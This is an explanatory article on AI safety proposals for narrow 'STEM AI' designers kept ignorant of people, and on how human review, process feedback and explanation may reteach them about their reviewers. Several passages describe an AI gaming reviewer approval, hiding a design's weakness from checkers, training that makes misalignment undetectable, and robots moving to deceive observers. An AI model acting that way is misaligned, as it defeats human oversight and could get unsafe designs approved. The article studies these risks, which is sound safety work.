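# Human review of narrow AI designers and the knowledge of people it requires

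## Narrow AI designers that are meant not to model people

A narrow AI designer is an AI system that its developers confine to producing designs, computer code, mathematical proofs or scientific results. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, have proposed also keeping the designer from learning about people at all. It might then design a new alloy or a faster chip with almost no information about what people believe, overlook or like to hear, which would leave it poorly equipped to deceive anyone.

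People would still have to check a narrow designer's work before anyone builds the bridge it designed or runs the code it wrote. A reviewer, who decides whether the output is correct and safe to use, must understand enough of it to find the mistakes. Reviewers therefore ask for explanations, documentation and readable code, all suited to human readers. Training a designer to supply these may teach it about those readers, and so restore the knowledge of people that the restriction removed.

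### Human models and the STEM AI proposal

A human model is information inside a system that lets it predict what people believe, notice, want or approve of. A program that learned Go purely by playing against itself has almost none of this information, while a chatbot trained on much of the public internet has a great deal. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approval, or how good something looks to someone with limited time. According to the paper, human models capture the judging procedures. Its example is a model that predicts very accurately whether a person would say yes or no to a description of an outcome. Such a model could predict every answer correctly and still be a poor guide to what is good for the person.

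An early version of the restriction appears in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an undated page on an AI alignment wiki to which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily. It describes a "behaviorist genie", a system that carries out limited orders and understands the material world very well but models minds only in restricted ways. A companion page lists the hazards that this might reduce, including manipulation of the system's programmers. One such system would detect whenever it was modelling a human, or anything partly affected by humans, and switch to an approved, simplified kind of model. The page allows a possible exception in which the system might have a better model of its programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them.

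Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adapted the idea to machine learning and called it STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. During training, they would use transparency tools, methods for reading what a neural network computes internally, to make sure that the model reasons about nothing outside those subjects. Work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring very large economic and medical benefits without any need to model people, and a system without complex models of human behaviour should be far less able to trick its users.

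Hubinger saw two unsolved problems with this design. He thought that the best possible problem-solver would probably acquire instrumental goals, meaning aims that serve almost any other aim, and that these would set it against people. The sandbox could also fail, because a model that considers only technical problems might build a second model that considers other things. He saw two possible remedies. Developers could prevent the trained model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or they could ensure that any such search was myopic, so that the model chose its output by a fixed standard and ignored the later consequences. He suggested that leaving out human models might make either condition easier to enforce, because modelling agents may push a system towards becoming an agent itself.

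Developers of current technical models start from quite different material. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of human-generated web pages, code, books, academic papers and news, then increased the emphasis on science, mathematics and coding. By then the training had already covered a vast record of how people argue, persuade and make mistakes. Microsoft AI's earlier *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) called for advanced systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". A system can be domain-specific in this sense, doing only chemistry, and still hold a detailed human model. STEM AI would narrow both the work and the knowledge behind it. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to form human models than one trained on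 human text and video.

### The independent audit

Hubinger's account of STEM AI covers the problems given to the system and the computation inside it, but not the people who would read its output. For the reasons to avoid human models, he pointed to Kumar and Garrabrant, whose first reason is about those readers.

They imagine a team that wants an advanced AI system to design the mass transit network for a new city. The team is fairly confident, but not certain, that the system is safe. It runs the system in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented data to see how the system copes with unfamiliar conditions. The system proposes networks that look reasonable and supports them with arguments, metrics and other evidence. The team must then decide whether to feed in the real city's data and build the network the system proposes.

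Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much a team can trust a transit design that looks good depends on whether the system that produced it used a human model. If it did not, the design's appeal to people is decent evidence that it is good, because the system had little information except facts about transit. If it did, the design may be suited both to moving passengers well and to winning the approval of the people who assess it. Where those aims conflict, the team has to worry that the design serves the second, since the assessment rests on human judgement and so rewards whatever appeals to it. They compare this with a student who prepares for an examination by studying past papers. The student's score then measures skill at passing the examination, and the higher it is, the weaker it becomes as a sign of knowledge of the subject.

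What the team wants is an independent audit: a check whose weak points the designer had no information about when it produced the work. Some illustrative numbers show how much can hang on it. Suppose that half of a designer's designs are good, and that 90% of the good ones pass review. If reviewers also pass 10% of the bad ones, the probability that a passed design is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9.

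Suppose a second designer produces good designs just as often but has a model of its reviewers, and 60% of its bad designs pass review. The share of its approved designs that are good becomes 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

| Bad designs that pass (illustrative) | All designs that pass | Passed designs that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, review is worthless because a passed design is no more likely to be good than one picked at random. In the middle column, reviewers see approvals rise from 50% to 75%, but they cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether the designs have really improved. If the share of good designs had risen to about 81% and reviewers still passed only 10% of the bad ones, 75% of designs would also pass, and nearly 98% of those would be good.

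The jump from 10% to 60% is an assumption, and the argument depends on how strong the case is for some such jump. Kumar and Garrabrant link the danger to how much easier it is to produce a bad design that looks good than to produce a good one. In a field where sham designs are hard to construct, a model of the reviewers would do less harm. A human model might also help good designs pass, by steering the designer towards a presentation that reviewers can follow. But in the example above, even if every good design passed, along with 60% of the bad ones, the figure would rise only from 0.6 to about 0.63. Another reply is that people dislike being fooled, so a system with a really good model of their preferences would have learned that too. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that people have this preference, but they worry that the safety of the whole arrangement then depends on the system having learned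 it correctly.

Leaving out human models does not make the audit wholly independent either. When reviewers find a flaw in a test design, the team will probably reject the design, debug the system and try again. Over several rounds, this favours versions of the system whose flaws the reviewers miss, even if no version contains any information about the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than the in-loop kind, in which the search for an output, or the training that shapes it, optimises for predicted approval. In-loop selection acts constantly, whereas debugging acts only when somebody rejects a design.

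MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a numerical example of a closely related contrast. Suppose that 10% of a laboratory's training ideas yield an aligned AI, one with the aims its developers intended, that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, and that a slight change would make any failing system pass. If the laboratory discards each system that fails and tries another idea at random, the system that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of ideas yield an aligned system that passes and another 9% yield a misaligned one that passes. If the laboratory instead makes passing the test part of the training objective, MacDermott expects the probability to stay near 10%, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. This second figure is a judgement about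 how training behaves and does not follow from the assumptions alone.

MacDermott concedes that real debugging is a better search than blind redrawing, because developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next. It can therefore overfit to the test, though he thinks it does so far less than direct training. Discarding the ideas that fail the test also helps less when the test is weaker and success is rarer. If 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass, it raises the chance of success to about 2%. One commenter added that the ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since alignment may be easy enough for many of them to work or so hard that none does. The same caution applies to a narrow designer. Engineers who repair a rejected system know which fault the reviewers caught, and they may fix that fault but leave related ones that are harder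 to see. Still, a few rejections reveal far less about the reviewers than a training signal that contains their verdict on every output.

### Legibility, explainability and two kinds of feedback

Reviewers can ask a designer for legible output, which a given reader can easily follow and check for errors. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines legibility as the property of reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Legibility is separate from correctness, since a clearly written argument may be wrong, and from completeness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the written reasoning that language models produce on the way to an answer. Under its scoring, a text in a language other than the user's can get no marks for legibility and full marks for containing all the reasoning that the answer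 needed.

Explainability concerns the system that produced the output. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a representation of the mechanisms behind an AI system's operation, which can show how the system reached a decision. A short proof that any mathematician can check is legible even if nobody knows how the program found it. A complete log of the ten million candidates a program tried before settling on a valve design explains a good deal about the program but may be useless for finding the corner of the valve that is prone to cracking. NIST advises fitting such descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill, so explanation, like legibility, depends on the reader.

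Developers can train for either property only through some signal, which is mainly of two kinds. Outcome feedback depends only on whether the result works. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a reward of 1 when a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and describes it as common in mathematics, coding, games and simulation. It is easy to collect wherever a verifier exists, but it does not show which step caused a failure. Process feedback depends on how the system reached or presented the result. Its standard form is a sum of scores, one for each step, with each step judged in light of the steps before it. These scores give the system more to learn from, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if their designers specify them badly.

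Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic problems. A model rewarded only for final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and one trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with right answers, human annotators found faulty steps in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model, though they disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. For example, the outcome-trained model correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but one of its steps said that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Its reward did not depend on whether the intermediate sentences made sense to a reader. The researchers expected the two kinds of feedback to differ more outside mathematics, where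 a bad step is less likely to spoil the result.

Their other example is a program that improves the layout of a computer chip using outcome feedback on power consumption and chip area, with no person judging how it arranges the parts. Process feedback would need experts in chip layout to judge the steps, and it would favour steps that those experts understand. Uesato and colleagues counted this as an advantage. Another advantage they named is that a system rewarded for people's judgement of each action gains nothing if their preferences later shift, whereas one rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction can gain by changing the users. The satisfaction example also shows that outcome feedback keeps people out of the task only when the outcome itself does not involve them, so a system measured by a reviewer's approval has the reviewer as part of its task.

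The advantage that Uesato and colleagues saw in process feedback is also a problem for anyone hoping to keep a designer ignorant of people. A score for how well an engineer could follow a chip's layout carries some information about that engineer, which training passes on to the designer, whereas a power reading carries almost none. Arbital had already listed as an unsolved problem how a system could explain things to its programmers without optimising them for how well it was "explaining". In 2021, after a long discussion with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised the main argument against avoiding human models as being that this rules out human oversight of the system's thinking, and such oversight might make the system a good deal safer. The two aims conflict because a system whose thinking people oversee is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy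 them.

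## What reviewers need, and whether supplying it takes a model of the reader

How much a designer must know about people to satisfy its reviewers depends on what the reviewers need from it. Some of any output determines how the finished object behaves, such as the dimensions of a machined part or the instructions a computer executes. The rest exists only for whoever checks the work. A rough test is whether deleting something would change the object's behavior. If it would not, the deleted part served only the reader.

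### A bracket, a program and a catalyst

Suppose that a designer proposes a steel bracket to hold a pump 30 centimetres out from a wall. The workshop needs the shape, the grade of steel, the tolerances and the welds. The reviewer, a mechanical engineer, has to work out where the bracket is most likely to fail and check for herself that it will hold there. If the bracket is a flat bar 50 millimetres wide and 20 millimetres thick, with a force of 2,000 newtons at its end, the greatest bending stress is

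6 × force × length ÷ (width × thickness²) = 6 × 2,000 × 0.3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.02²) = 180 million pascals.

The bracket seems safe because ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at about 250 million pascals, but the calculation assumes a steady load. If the pump's vibration raises the peak force by half, the stress reaches 270 million pascals and the bracket bends. The arithmetic is correct, so the engineer can catch the fault only by noticing that vibration is missing. A line in the design report that reads "steady load assumed" makes this much easier, though deleting it would not change the bracket. The names of the parts, the order of the calculations and the rationale, such as a note that a thinner bar failed at the weld, also help the engineer without changing the bracket. A warning such as "Do not fit a heavier pump" doesn't change the bracket either, but it may affect what happens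 to it, because the people who install and maintain the pump also read the warning.

Reviewing a program that deletes customer records after 90 days requires different knowledge. The reviewer must be able to predict what the program will do with any input, including inputs that nobody had in mind when it was written, and compare that with what the company wants. For example, she may need to check whether it would wrongly delete a record that a court has ordered the company to keep. Names and comments help a great deal with this. She can quickly find where the 90-day limit is set if the variable is called "retention_days", but she would have to trace one called "x7" through the whole file. The program would run the same without the comments or the helpful name. A programmer can usually also split one long routine into ten short ones without changing the result.

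A program runs the same way whatever its variables are called, so running it does not expose a misleading name. If "retention_days" actually holds a number of hours, the tests will pass or fail the same way they would with an accurate name, but a reviewer who trusts the name may miss the fault. Outcome feedback therefore gives a designer no reason to label anything truthfully, and reviewers who want good labels must get them some other way.

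A scientific result is itself a claim. Suppose the designer reports that a new catalyst doubles the yield of a chemical reaction. A laboratory needs the recipe to make the catalyst, but a reviewer must also judge whether the data support the claim, think of other explanations for them, and decide whether the experiment is worth repeating. She also needs to know how many other catalysts the designer tried, which the recipe doesn't show. If the designer tested 400 useless catalysts and counted as a success any result that chance produces one time in twenty, the tests would produce about 20 false successes on average. Any of these would look like a discovery if the designer reported it without the other tests. Repeating the experiment would probably expose the error, but that may take months, and nobody can repeat every experiment.

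In all three cases, much of the information that serves only the reader is facts about the work. A designer could report the steady-load assumption, the unit of a variable or the number of failed attempts while knowing nothing about its reviewer. Choosing which facts to report is harder. The bracket calculation also assumes that the wall is solid, that the steel matches its grade and that nobody will stand on the pump. An engineer wants to hear about the assumptions that could fail and that she might otherwise overlook, and engineers differ in what they might overlook.

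### Review load and legal duties

The choice matters more when reviewers are short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

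| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Since the total roughly tripled, these shares imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

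The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that such measures miss problems that develop slowly, such as code becoming hard to maintain. They studied one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending on AI tools, so the figures may not apply to other companies, let alone to reviewers of bridges or catalysts. At this company, most of the extra review work went to automated review and to approvals without comment. Under those conditions, a change that is quick to approve has an advantage over one that invites questions, whether or not it is easier to check.

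*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having people review everything AI writes is unsustainable, because the queue grows as fast as the AI can write and review becomes a formality. It proposes that a separate AI agent review the code and call in a person only when it is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. Fewer people would then read the code, but they would get the difficult cases, where they most need explanations. There is some evidence that AI reviewers have not matched human ones. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers, a significantly higher share than of those from AI agents. The AI suggestions they adopted also increased the code's size and complexity more than the human ones did. Adoption is an imperfect measure, since programmers may simply trust their colleagues more.

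Another way to save reviewers' time is to show them where errors are likely. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund. He estimated how much of the output a person would have to check, starting with the items in which the model had least confidence, to leave errors in no more than 1% of all items. Without stated confidence, his method puts the share at 100%, since the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. When Ahuja required the models to cite the passage behind each item and state their confidence in it, the share fell to 49%, although the models were no more accurate. The remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 cases.

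This was a small study by one researcher, and when the models summarised long, real filings, their stated confidence barely predicted whether they were right. But the two aids he tested, citations and confidence figures, are attractive for a narrow designer because both are about the work, and a system can supply them without knowing who will read them.

The EU AI Act makes some of what reviewers need a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI that acts as a safety component in some regulated products. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that deployers can understand, covering its purpose, accuracy, known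 risks and arrangements for human oversight. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The high-risk category depends on use, so power alone would not put a system that designs alloys in a laboratory into it.

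The duties also do not settle how much such a system must know about people. A company's staff can write the instructions, just as they write the manual for a lathe, so this requirement does not mean the system needs a model of people. Making individual outputs interpretable is different if the system writes its own explanations, because someone or something must then decide what each explanation should contain.

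### Choosing what a listener needs to hear

People choose what to include in an explanation partly by estimating what the listener already knows. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks why a bracket is 20 millimetres thick probably wants to know why it isn't 10. People also expect to hear only one or two causes, chosen from a list that could be almost endless.

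In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner who already knew about George, about the fight, or about neither. Participants adapted their explanations to give causes they thought their partner did not know.

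The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized this idea. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and an explanation as information that rules out enough of these situations to identify the cause. Suppose the bracket has broken and an engineer has narrowed the cause to an overload or a bad weld. "The weld was sound" is a full explanation for her, but it would explain very little to someone who also suspected the steel. An explainer who does not know which possibilities the engineer has in mind therefore cannot tell whether that sentence is enough.

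An explainer with no model of the listener could instead say everything, but surplus information can distort people's judgement as well as take up their time. In another experiment in Miller's review, people predicted the grades of a student called David after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions moved towards the middle, as though the extra facts had diluted the useful one. A 300-page design report might dilute its one sentence about steady loads in the same way. But the effect disappeared in a later study, when participants were told that the facts had been picked at random. People seem to assume that a speaker has chosen each fact for a reason. If so, a designer might be able to give reviewers a complete list without misleading them, provided they know that nobody selected what is on it, though they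 would still have to read it all.

Fitting an explanation to its listener can also make it less accurate. People in one study who had to explain a patient's symptoms tended to prefer a single disease to a combination of diseases, even after learning that the combination was more likely, unless the difference in likelihood was large. Miller suggests that if a system is meant to win its users' trust, it should give simplicity, generality and coherence at least as much weight as likelihood. This may be sensible for a program that recommends songs, but it would be dangerous for a reviewer who must decide whether a bracket will hold, because a simple, coherent explanation that is false could lead her to approve a bad design.

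Miller wrote about everyday explanation between people, who already understand a lot about one another, whether or not the explanation requires it. The way they explain things therefore doesn't show how little a machine could know about its user and still explain things to them. Miller sets the minimum quite low. He says a system should at least keep track of what it has already explained, and he counts this as a simple model of the other party. He also describes EDGE, an early program by the researcher Alison Cawsey that explained complex principles in conversation. EDGE recorded what the user knew about the topic and how expert they were, which it worked out by asking questions, tracking requests for clarification and drawing logical inferences from the answers. A record like this is a human model, but it contains nothing about what the person wants or how to win their approval. Cawsey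 tested EDGE on only a few people and without a formal comparison, so it remains uncertain how well it explained things.

### Explanations that change the listener's model

Research on automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, defines the listener's role more exactly. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts with a robot and a person who have different models of the same task. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. The robot's plan has the lowest total cost in the robot's model, but in the person's model it may look wasteful or not work at all. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, after which the plan makes sense.

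They call an explanation complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so that the person can find no better alternative. The shortest complete explanation solves the following problem:

choose M′ to minimise |M′ Δ M_H|, subject to C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

Here π is the robot's plan, M_H is the person's model, and M′ is the corrected version of that model. |M′ Δ M_H| is the number of facts on which M′ and M_H differ, C(π, M′) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, and C*(M′) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model.

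Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. To carry a block from one place to another, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. The person does not know that Fetch may topple over if it moves with its arm out, so in their model three actions are enough and the robot's four-action plan looks wasteful. The shortest complete explanation is the single fact that Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving. Once the person accepts this, the shortest plan in their model also has four actions, and the robot's plan no longer looks wasteful.

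The robot leaves out two other facts. Fetch must also crouch before moving, and tucking in the arm makes it crouch automatically. The person does not need to know either fact to accept the plan. But if they later learned only that Fetch must crouch, the plan would seem to be missing a step, and they would need the other fact to see that the plan still works. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, which no later correction can invalidate but which is often longer. A reviewer of dangerous work would have good reason to ask for a monotonic explanation, since one that stops as soon as she is satisfied may leave out the fact that would have changed her mind.

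The method has a separate rule for honesty, which requires every correction to bring the person's model closer to the robot's. The robot can therefore tell the person only things that are true according to its own model. Without this rule, the same search, using the same model of the person, would find the smallest change, true or false, that makes the plan look optimal.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the person's model of the task, in the same format as its own, and that the person plans as well as the robot. They acknowledge that in practice a robot would have to learn the person's model. Even so, that model is narrow, containing one person's beliefs about blocks and arms but nothing about vanity or impatience. A robot without it could still give the person its own entire model of the task. This explanation would be complete, but for a real engineering project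 it might be enormous.

Developers have some reason to make the narrow model richer. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that there may be several shortest explanations. Users value some of them more than others, although they are equivalent in theory. To choose the one its user would like best, a system would need information about the user's tastes as well as their beliefs. Its developers could withhold the information about tastes and have the system choose at random, which would be somewhat less convenient.

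*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) has the person do the selecting instead. If someone asks Fetch why it tucks in its arm rather than moving straight away, the planner adds the constraint "do not tuck in the arm" and tries to solve the task again. It finds no workable plan, which answers the question. The planner does not have to store or guess what the person believes, because the question contains all that it needs. An engineer could examine the bracket in the same way, by asking for a version 10 millimetres thick and looking at where it fails.

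This method counts against any strict claim that a system must model its listeners to explain things to them. However, it requires listeners who know what to ask. An engineer who has forgotten about vibration will not ask for a bracket that can withstand it, so the method helps her least with the faults she does not suspect. A checklist of standard questions would cover some of these faults, but only those its author had thought of.

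### Legible and deceptive robot motion

Robots can also make themselves understood through the way they move. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two qualities that a movement can have. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the movement. This is a narrower sense of legibility than the one that applies to proofs and code, but it has the advantage of an exact formula:

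legibility = ∫ P(G | movement up to time t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt.

G is the robot's actual goal, T is the duration of the movement, and P is the probability that an observer would assign to G after watching up to time t. The factor T − t gives earlier moments more weight, because knowing what a robot is reaching for is more useful at the start than at the end.

To calculate P, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. For a robot that has gone from its starting point S to a point Q, the probability of each possible goal is proportional to

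P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]).

P(G) is how likely the goal G seemed beforehand, C is the cost of the movement so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of moving between two points. The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour the robot would be making if G were its goal, and a bigger detour makes G less likely.

Suppose that a robot hand is about to reach for one of two bottles. Both are 4 units in front of it, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right, so each is 5 units away. The robot wants the bottle on the right. The observer initially thinks the two equally likely, and for simplicity paths are compared only by distance. If the hand moves 1 unit straight towards the right-hand bottle, that bottle is now 4 units away and the left-hand one about 4.82. Counting the unit already travelled, the detour is 0 for the right-hand bottle and 0.82 for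 the left-hand one, so the observer's probability for the right-hand bottle is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.82)), or about 69%. The same calculation gives the probabilities for other opening moves.

| First unit of movement | Observer's probability for the right-hand bottle |
|---|---|
| Straight towards the right-hand bottle | 69% |
| Directly to the right | 77% |
| Directly to the left | 23% |

Moving directly to the right first makes the trip about 9% longer and would seem odd to an observer who knew the goal. This path is less predictable than the straight line but more legible, because it takes the hand further from the bottle the robot is not reaching for. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments with people that predictability and legibility can conflict in this way.

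The last row of the table shows that the same formula can be used to mislead. *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) studied robots that conceal their goal, and the journal version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), takes its model of the observer from the earlier work on legibility. A robot can make its goal clear by choosing movements that lead the observer to assign that goal a high probability, so it can deceive by choosing movements that make the probability low. The deception worked on human observers, but the strategy that was best for a single encounter lost its advantage when the robot had to deceive the same people repeatedly. The researchers also suggested that a robot could use the model to calculate how misleading a movement is and so avoid misleading people by accident.

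None of this required a detailed understanding of people. The observer in the formula has no memory, moods or expertise, and expects only that robots will not waste effort. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa noted in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods had also assumed an observer who could see everything the robot did. Real people watch from one place, and a sideways swing that is obvious from the front may be hard to see from the side. Adding a viewpoint makes the model more realistic, but engineers can still write it by hand, inspect it line by line and keep it fixed however many people the robot meets.

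Developers of a narrow designer could do something similar. They might write a short profile of its intended reader, say a mechanical engineer who knows statics but has never seen this factory, and have the designer use it to decide which assumptions to spell out. The designer would then know nothing about its readers beyond the profile and whatever it had picked up in training. It is unclear whether such a profile would be good enough for complicated work, since a two-bottle table is far simpler than a chip or a drug trial. In the robot experiments, the researchers themselves also decided whether the robot should inform or deceive its observer, a safeguard that a trained system may lack. If a designer were trained on its reviewers' approval, the training signal would influence that choice.

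A small, fixed model of people can be harmful if it covers something the review depends on, which matters more than its size. The robot could use its model to mislead someone about which bottle is its goal, but about very little else. A designer's model might contain only the information that its reviewers check steady loads and seldom ask about vibration. The designer could use this to decide that the bracket needs a prominent warning about vibration, or to put the bracket's weakness where nobody will look for it.

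## How much review teaches a system about its reviewers

A designer might learn what its reviewers notice and overlook from five sources: its training data, the tasks people set it, verdicts on its results, comments on how it reached them, and the repairs its developers make after a failed review. Some of these sources can reveal far more than others, so a restriction that blocks a minor source may leave a major one available.

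### Five channels

Training data can reveal a great deal about people even when it isn't about psychology. A calculus textbook warns that students forget the constant of integration. Old computer code contains comments on the parts that confused earlier programmers, and discussions on technical forums show which explanations satisfied the person who asked. A system that learns engineering from these sources also learns what engineers notice and get wrong.

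It is hard to keep a task description free of information about people. As Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out in *Thoughts on Human Models*, it is difficult to specify a transit network for people without referring to people, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. This information varies in how much it would help a designer mislead people. A rule that stairs must rise no more than 18 centimetres per step reveals something about human legs, but a rule that the emergency stop must be large, red and within arm's reach also reveals that people under stress overlook small grey buttons, which would be more useful for misleading them.

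The simplest form of review is to accept or reject the result. Comments on the process contain more information. From "I couldn't follow the weld calculation", the designer can learn both that something was wrong and which part of its work the reviewer found difficult.

Debugging draws on what the developers themselves know, and how much information it gives a designer about its reviewers depends on what the developers do. If they build 1,000 versions of the designer and keep the one that fares best in review, their choice conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, where a bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If they respond to a rejection by writing 5,000 new training examples of drawings that engineers find clear, debugging can convey as much information as those examples contain.

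### Garrabrant and Shah on process feedback

In February 2021 Garrabrant and Shah discussed whether human oversight gives a system knowledge of people when its task has nothing to do with them. Shah initially expected that how much a system models people, on a scale from 0 to 10, would depend mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on where the training feedback comes from. Their main example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which a system learns, over many rounds, from human experts who have AI assistants. Shah thought developers could use it to build a very capable physics system that knew little about people.

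Garrabrant replied that the experts would have to oversee the system's work as well as do physics. Even if people had a knack for solving differential equations that was not specifically human, oversight would draw on the full richness of human judgement. Shah restated the point in terms of feedback. Results can be nearly independent of people, but there seems to be no correct standard, independent of people, for judging how a system reached them. Feedback on process will therefore contain a good deal of information about the people who give it, and the system will pick that up. Garrabrant thought this was probably right, and noted that it went further than what he had said. Shah provisionally accepted it for systems that do physics, and said later that he had not appreciated the point when the discussion started.

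Shah guessed, using made-up figures to illustrate the contrast, that process feedback would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% to that in a sales or marketing system. Both figures could be right even if process feedback added the same amount to each system. If the physics system starts with 1 unit of information about people and gains 9, it ends with ten times as much. A marketing system that starts with 900 units and gains the same 9 ends with 1% more.

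The tenfold figure therefore applies to a physics system that starts out knowing almost nothing about people. A physics designer built on a general language model starts with knowledge of people much closer to the marketing system's, however abstract its task, so process feedback would make little difference to the total. Garrabrant added that even where the total hardly changes, process feedback might still bring a system closer to manipulating people.

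Both men spoke of mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Garrabrant did not want to use it as the actual test of whether a system models people. It is impractical to compute for a real system, and the test would be too easy to pass, since a physics system and a human brain both reflect the same physical world. One listener suggested counting only the information the two share beyond physics and other background facts. Garrabrant thought the right measure might be a concept nobody has invented yet.

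Developers can avoid the whole problem by giving feedback on results alone. Shah pointed out that even iterated distillation and amplification could work this way, with people recording only their results or an automatic check replacing them. But neither he nor Garrabrant was enthusiastic about that version, because it loses the oversight that makes the method attractive.

### An upper bound on what verdicts reveal

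Shah's figures had no measurement behind them, but information theory limits what verdicts on results can carry. If reviewers accept a share p of the outputs, each verdict has an average information content, or entropy, of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Someone who already has the outputs can learn at most n × H(p) bits about the reviewers from n verdicts, where p is the acceptance rate and H is the binary entropy function. At 50% acceptance H is 1, so 10,000 verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as a page of plain text stored on a computer. At 99% acceptance H is about 0.081, and the same number of verdicts carry at most about 808 bits. Most of this comes from the 100 rejections, which carry about 6.6 bits each because they are rare, compared with about 0.015 bits for each of the 9,900 acceptances.

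Much of that information is about the work. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the independent audit, that half of the designs are good and that reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A designer that could already tell its good designs from its bad ones would predict nine verdicts out of ten correctly. It could learn where the reviewers go wrong only from the remaining uncertainty, which is H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits per verdict, and part of that would be chance. The limit for 10,000 verdicts falls to about 4,700 bits.

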